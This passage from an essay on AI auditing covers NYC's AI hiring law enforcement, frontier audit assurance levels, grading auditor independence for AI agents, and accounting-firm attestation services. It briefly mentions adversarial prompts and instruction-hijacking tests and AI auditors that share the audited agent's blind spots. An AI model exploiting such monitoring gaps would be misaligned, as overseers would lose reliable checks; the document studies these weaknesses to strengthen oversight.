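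Neither number can be turned into a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many employers the law covers. The city's rules apply only if an employer relies entirely on the tool, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer can therefore decide that it has nothing to publish because its recruiters still make up their own minds. PwC reserves the right to argue that its tool falls outside the law.

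Groves concluded that the law had failed to create a robust system of third-party audits. The auditors had trouble getting data from the companies and had no clear standard for their role. But they welcomed having one fixed calculation to perform, and said that some companies had adopted broader responsible AI practices because of the law. One interviewee, who sold preparation for these audits, described the law as a necessary first attempt that was bound to turn out badly.

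In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The Comptroller called that enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account by a firm that sells such audits, lists doubts about the auditors' independence among the potential problems.

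The department relied mainly on complaints, and in 2024 it said it had received none. This is poor evidence that candidates were content, because when the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

In Golbin's terms, the Comptroller acted as a third line, because it examined the people responsible for reviewing the audits and found that their controls did not work. The experience is weaker evidence against using outside auditors, since nobody has shown that internal teams would have done better, and the law's narrow scope and lax enforcement would have limited any auditor. But requiring an independent audit achieves little if nobody verifies that the auditor was independent.

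Enforcement may become stricter. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, though Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to start looking for violations before receiving complaints. It has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research division. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* named algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advised companies to list the hiring tools they use.

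### Standards, disclosure and deeper access

Nobody appears to have published a reply to Golbin by name, so the proposals below are views on the practice she describes.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* blames much of the problem on missing standards. Its team listed 438 people and 189 organisations with some connection to AI audits, surveyed 152 people and interviewed leading figures. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, said that AI auditing "isn't really a thing at this point". Without agreed standards, a company can announce that its system has passed an audit and nobody can tell what that means. The paper recommends compulsory independent audits against defined standards, with the key findings disclosed so that other experts can review them. It also recommends formally evaluating auditors and involving the people a system is most likely to harm in the audit. Only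 56 of the 152 respondents had worked on an audit, so the survey reflects the opinions of interested observers as much as experience.

Golbin's published work fits some of this. The 2021 paper reports its methods and results in enough detail for others to criticise them, which is more than HireVue allowed. It mentions stakeholders' interests only in an appendix, as something an assessment "may" take into account.

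*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication is not enough for the companies that build the most capable models, because some details would help criminals or competitors and have to stay secret. It calls for auditors who can interview staff and have deep access to confidential material, including the inside of the model and records of its training and of management decisions. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. The auditors would examine the whole company, since a model used only internally can also do harm.

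The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, for technical and organisational reasons.

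Deep access makes an auditor more dependent on the company's goodwill, and the paper proposes several safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have to wait before starting their new jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The paper also proposes finding other ways to pay for audits. These precautions are sensible, but many of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from more demand for assessments.

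The paper argues that if a company builds on someone else's frontier model, an audit of the company can be fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. For example, if the lender replaced its credit model with a commercial language model, its risk team and internal auditors could test the answers and check the approvals, but they would still have to rely on the developer's claims about much of the rest.

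### Grading independence

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (September 2026), Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that it is a mistake to call an auditor simply independent or not. They propose giving each audit three marks, each scored from 0 to 3. Their proposal concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and audits in which another AI agent does some of the checking.

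An audit gets three marks, and the lowest is its overall grade. The first mark is for who controls the auditor. Operators who review their own system get 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, and a separate firm that the audited company pays gets 2. An auditor gets 3 only if someone other than the audited company appoints and pays it and it has enforceable rights of access. The second mark depends on how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and the third on how hard it would be to tamper with the evidence. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor used the same model as the audited agent and relied on the agent's own account of its actions, the grade would be 0.

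Shared technology matters because two similar models tend to overlook the same things. If the agent and the auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*, then

probability that both miss it = *p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With *p* at 10%, both miss 1% of faults if their mistakes are unrelated, and 10% if they always fail together, in which case the auditor adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.44, and both would then miss about 5%. They warn that those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not carry over to audits.

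They also estimated how often different arrangements would catch and report a fault that the agent had missed. An internal team with separate technology and tamper-proof records did so in 56% of cases on average, and an outside firm that used the agent's own model family did so in 29%. These figures follow from assumptions about how often each kind of auditor notices and reports faults, and nobody has measured them on real audits. They suggest that an outside firm could be a worse choice than an internal team if its tools were too similar to the agent's.

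Taking the lowest mark is also questionable because it assumes that a 2 for control is equivalent to a 2 for evidence, which Ghanem and Al-Bander concede is not guaranteed. Their scheme grades the internal team 1 and the outside firm 0, the same order as the estimates, but dividing the scales differently could change the grades without any change in the audits.

They consider a conventional audit sufficient for a simple classifier that scores applications and leaves the decision to a human, so most of the scheme would not apply to PwC's hate speech model. As a rough guide, the team in the 2021 study would still get 1 on the scale for control, and PwC would get 2 because the client it audits pays it. The provisional minimum for a high-risk agent is 2 on every scale. For a safety-critical agent, the minimum for control is 3, which a firm cannot reach while the company it audits pays it.

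## What can an accounting firm attest to about an AI system?

Companies pay accounting firms for independent opinions, mostly about the companies' own accounts. Several firms now also offer opinions about AI systems, which professional standards already allow. The main international standard is ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for assurance on anything other than past financial results. American accountants follow similar attestation standards from their professional body, the AICPA.

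### How it compares with a financial audit

Brown (2026) explains in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* how ISAE 3000 would apply to AI. Brown runs BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems under that standard, and so has a commercial interest in its use. The standard defines five roles. In the credit model example, the lender is responsible for the model, and its data scientists or an outside specialist measure the model against the criteria. Someone commissions the engagement, an accountant reports a conclusion, and a regulator or a bank relies on that conclusion. The lender may fill the first three roles itself.

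| Step | Audit of the lender's accounts | Attestation on its credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Its finances | The model's decisions, or the controls around them |
| Criteria | Published accounting standards | Often written for the engagement |
| Evidence | Invoices, bank records, tests of controls | Test results, logs, approvals, reruns of the model |
| Period | A completed financial year | Some months, or the life of one model version |
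| Conclusion | Whether the accounts are fairly presented | Whether the lender's statement about the model is correct |
| Readers | Investors and creditors | Regulators, customers, buyers of its loans |

An accountant can give two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for instance that the lender's statement is correct in all important respects. For *limited assurance*, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything suggested that the statement was materially wrong. In either case, the accountant may check someone else's measurements or make the measurements directly. A reader who sees only the word "assurance" on the lender's website cannot tell which of these four kinds of engagement the lender bought.

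The criteria are harder to settle than the form of the conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Accountants can presume that criteria from a recognised body are suitable, but Brown notes that most criteria for AI are still written for each engagement, so the accountant has to judge whether they are suitable.

The lender's model, for example, passed the test for equal error rates but failed the four-fifths rule. If the lender knew this and asked for a report on error rates alone, the report could be accurate, but the accountant should first ask whether criteria that omit the failed test are neutral and complete.

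### What a sample of past outputs can show

The accounts for a finished year describe events that will not change, but someone who reads a report on an AI system usually wants to know how the system will behave next month. In an article on preparing for audits, PwC notes that many AI systems are probabilistic, meaning they generate results from likelihoods rather than fixed rules. Auditors will therefore probably ask how a company manages the risk this creates. The same input can give a different output on a second run, so one correct answer does not prove that the next will be correct.

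An invented example gives an idea of the size of the problem. The lender uses a language model to read applicants' incomes from their payslips and other records. An accountant checks 300 randomly chosen readings and finds no mistakes. The highest error rate *r* that would still produce a clean sample one time in 20 is the solution of

(1 − *r*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1%. The accountant could reasonably conclude that the error rate in that period was no higher than about 1%.

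Suppose the model misreads 0.5% of ordinary payslips and 10% of the records that self-employed people send in. If 5% of applicants are self-employed, the overall error rate is just under 1%. If the lender starts advertising to self-employed people and their share rises to 30%, the error rate rises to about 3.4%, even though the model hasn't changed. This is a form of *drift*, a decline in performance as conditions move away from those in which the developers tested a system. If the supplier then replaces the model with a new version, the 300 readings are evidence only about the old one.

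Financial auditors also work from samples, and investors use old accounts to guess at future profits, so the difference is one of degree. But accountants have had a long time to agree on how large a sample should be and how large an error must be to matter, and Brown lists both questions as unsettled for AI.

Credit decisions pose a further difficulty because the lender eventually learns whether the people it approved repaid their debts, but never whether the people it rejected would have. An error rate that includes rejected applicants therefore depends on an estimate of whether they would have repaid, and an accountant can't check this estimate the way they can check a disputed invoice with the customer.

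### A clean report on controls and a faulty model

Auditors can examine a company's procedures instead of the model's outputs. PwC says a fixed accuracy threshold may not be feasible when a company uses generative AI to write financial disclosures. Auditors may then look at how staff write the prompts, who reviews the text and how the company checks for invented facts. If the company's rules require a risk assessment before release, auditors may ask for the reviewers' comments as proof that the assessment took place.

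A conclusion about controls is useful, but it doesn't show that the model is accurate. Imagine that the lender released ten versions of its payslip reader last year. A risk manager approved the test results for every one, and the lender kept all the records. An accountant could truthfully report that the control worked throughout the year, even though the model misread self-employed people's incomes 10% of the time. The manager never saw that error rate because the test data contained only ordinary payslips.

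A stricter criterion, such as a rule that the test data must resemble current applicants, would catch this fault, but someone would have to think of the next one. The alternative is to attest to the system's behaviour directly, which takes more technical skill and agreed measures. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expected engagements about how a system functions to be more likely at companies that develop AI, and engagements about governance to be more likely at companies that use it. A customer relying on a purchased model might then need both reports.

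### What PwC and its competitors sell

PwC (2025) launched Assurance for AI in the United States on 3 June 2025. In the launch announcement, PwC promises an "independent perspective" on a system's integrity, robustness and fairness, and assessments of governance, controls, data and the client's own testing. It describes all of this as independent assurance "and other related services", without saying which parts end in a formal opinion. The formal product appears to be the AI Risk Report, which PwC prepares under AICPA standards. According to the firm, these reports give evidence that companies design, deploy and manage their systems to produce consistent and reliable results. PwC refers to "recognized criteria" and "leading frameworks" but does not name them in its description of the service.

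The British launch followed on 22 July 2025, and PwC UK (2025) described the offering more precisely. Its formal assurance covers a client's "relevant controls" around AI systems, under standards from bodies such as the IAASB. It lists testing for accuracy, fairness, explainability and robustness among its advisory services, which it calls distinct from the new offering. A British client could therefore get a formal opinion on its controls, but measurements like those in the 2021 hate speech study would come as advice to management. This division is cautious, and it does not improve the situation of the lender's self-employed applicants.

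These are all the firm's own claims. Neither announcement names Golbin, and she is not among the contacts for the AI Risk Report or the article on audits.

PwC called its American service the first of its kind, but competitors soon followed. In September, Bramwell (2025) reported in *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* that KPMG would test clients' models with statistical methods and also give formal assurance. For the formal assurance, KPMG named frameworks including FedRAMP, which covers cloud services that the US government uses, and HITRUST, which covers information security. These are established criteria, but they were not written to measure whether a model's answers are right. EY told the Journal of Accountancy that it was updating its existing reports and developing attestation services for the whole life of an AI system.

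Many of these services build on SOC reports, in which an accountant examines the controls of a company that provides services to others. SOC 2, the best-known kind for technology companies, covers security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but not fairness. The AICPA published a draft revision of the SOC 2 criteria in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG had expected the changes to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

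### Certificates for organisations and for AI agents

A company can also seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate confirms that the company has policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and records that meet the standard. As Brown points out, a company could hold one and still deploy a biased hiring model. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific requirements, including on auditors' competence, to the general rules for certification bodies. Accounting firms have entered this market. Schellman describes itself as the first certifier of ISO/IEC 42001 to gain accreditation from ANAB, an American accreditation body. CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reported Aprio's accreditation in July.

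In October 2026 the AICPA moved closer to testing behaviour. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA had partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Their joint offering combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, the company's standard for AI agents, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says the auditor reviews the agent's code, settings and logs. The agent must also face thousands of adversarial prompts, which testers write to make it misbehave.

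KPMG put one of its own tools through AIUC-1. CFO Dive reported that the tool went through more than 900 tests, covering invented facts, unsafe content and attempts to hijack its instructions, and that KPMG said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. These tests provide evidence of how the tool behaves, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. However, they do not show how often customers will encounter errors, because testers choose such prompts for their difficulty rather than sampling ordinary use at random.

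Independence is another weakness of the arrangement. AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the technical tests, while the vendor chooses which agent to submit and which auditor to hire. Sensiba says that AIUC revises the standard every quarter. This helps the standard keep up with new kinds of attack, but two agents certified six months apart may have met different criteria.

### The Carnegie Mellon framework

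In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University make a more open proposal, a framework with four parts. A responsibility matrix shows who should be involved at each stage of a system's life, from leaders and developers to the people it affects. An interview protocol gives the assessor questions for each of them. The assessor then uses a maturity matrix to grade the process and its outcomes from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template to turn the grades into an overall result with recommendations. Assessors give the lowest overall result when they did not get enough access to reach a judgment. A PwC-sponsored centre paid for part of the research.

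The framework's first question, before anyone builds a model, is whether AI is worth using at all. Golbin thought developers asked this too rarely. The matrix makes the answer easier to assess by including questions such as whether the team knows how people do the job today and whether the new system would fit into their work.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. The first was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, where they interviewed four employees. Leaders had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the company was doing something with AI, though there was little evidence that it was technically feasible. One designer described the work as "building something that no one was asking for", and the company had withdrawn the tool by the time of the study. The second was a system to help a public agency allocate housing assistance,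 where they interviewed seven people. One of them, who used the system, wanted to know how it affected the people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

The pilots revealed problems that an accuracy test would have missed. But the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested only the half of the framework that deals with process. They also did not interview anyone from the communities the systems affected.

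The researchers recruited six experts in assurance, auditing or governance through their professional network, industry organisations and referrals. After a ten-minute presentation, they asked the experts to predict how well the framework would work. Most thought it was sound and expected professionals to find it usable. One found it too high-level, and another could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The study is therefore early evidence that the method can raise useful questions, and Kim and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it improves systems.

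They distinguish audit from assurance, a contrast they say comes from business accounting. In their account, an audit looks at outcomes, usually after deployment, to find violations. Assurance also looks at the process, continues throughout a system's life and helps people improve it.

The accounting profession distinguishes assurance from audit differently. The IAASB treats assurance as the broad category, in which an independent practitioner gives users a conclusion about a subject measured against criteria. A financial audit is one type of assurance, and it gives reasonable assurance about past financial statements. Financial auditors routinely examine controls as well as figures. Kim and colleagues agree that an audit can be part of assurance, but the accountants' definition does not depend on whether the work is constructive or examines processes.

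The difference affects the assessor's independence. Two of the experts wanted an ongoing partnership between the assessor and the developer. An assessor who tells the lender how to fix its model and later reports that the model is sound is partly judging their own advice. The framework also counts anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system as a third party. Read literally, that would include the lender's own risk department.

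### Payment, advice and missing criteria

The client normally pays the accountant, who may hope to be hired again. Accountants can reply that this is also true of financial audits, and that they work under licences, ethical rules and quality checks that most other AI assessors lack. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) announced a joint paper with the AICPA that makes a similar case for the profession. The AICPA's ethics committee has clarified its independence rules for attestation, effective 15 June 2026.

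These rules have not removed the pressure. The Journal of Accountancy, which the AICPA publishes, has reported that accountants warn a push for "fast and easy" SOC reports may reduce quality and objectivity. If clients can shop for a quick report about their security, they can probably do the same for AI. A regulator that chose the auditor would reduce this pressure, but most AI assurance is voluntary, with no regulator involved.

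Selling advice and assurance together creates a second conflict. A firm that helped the lender design its controls would have a reason not to find fault with them. Having both kinds of work in one firm does have some merit, since Brown observes that people with the technical skills often lack training in assurance, and people trained in assurance often lack the technical skills. Golbin's move from advisory work brought technical skills into an assurance group. PwC UK's distinction between the two services is sensible, but it would not by itself stop a client from buying both. A reader of the lender's report would want to know what else the firm had sold the lender, and whether the firm had worked on the same model.

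The lack of accepted criteria is the hardest objection to answer, because the firms could not fix it by behaving better. Brown argues that people in AI policy waste effort reinventing independence rules and report formats that accountants settled long ago. Brown thinks AI assurance still lacks suitable criteria for claims about how a system behaves, guidance on evidence from systems whose outputs vary, and people trained in both AI and accounting.

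Brown's main evidence is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including their recommendation and moderation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. By Brown's account, the large accounting firms could assess procedures, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. But they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were few criteria and each firm had to develop its own. BABL AI had lobbied for the use of ISAE 3000, so this is an interested participant's account, though it includes an unflattering result.

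The argument is persuasive about report formats and levels of assurance but less complete on independence. Older rules about fees and family ties do not cover an auditor whose AI tools share the blind spots of the system being audited. Accountants also cannot settle every missing criterion through technical work. For example, legislators and borrowers should help decide which definition of fairness a lender should meet.

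The attestation standards change slowly. In February, AICPA (2026) announced a general revision, partly to deal with emerging areas of assurance. The proposed rules would apply to engagements from June 2029, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Public Comment on Proposed Updates to Attestation Standards*. That pace may be acceptable for rules about evidence and reporting if others can update the criteria for AI more quickly.

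The British government is trying to build up the profession at the same time. Its Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap of September 2025, as Brown describes it, committed £11 million to an innovation fund and set up a consortium to prepare a code of ethics and a skills framework. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, had argued that July that a few consultancies should not dominate the profession. Brown considers these efforts compatible with the accountants' standards. The two may conflict in practice, because a large accounting firm already has the licences and quality systems that the standards expect, and a small group of specialists in testing models would have to pay to acquire them.
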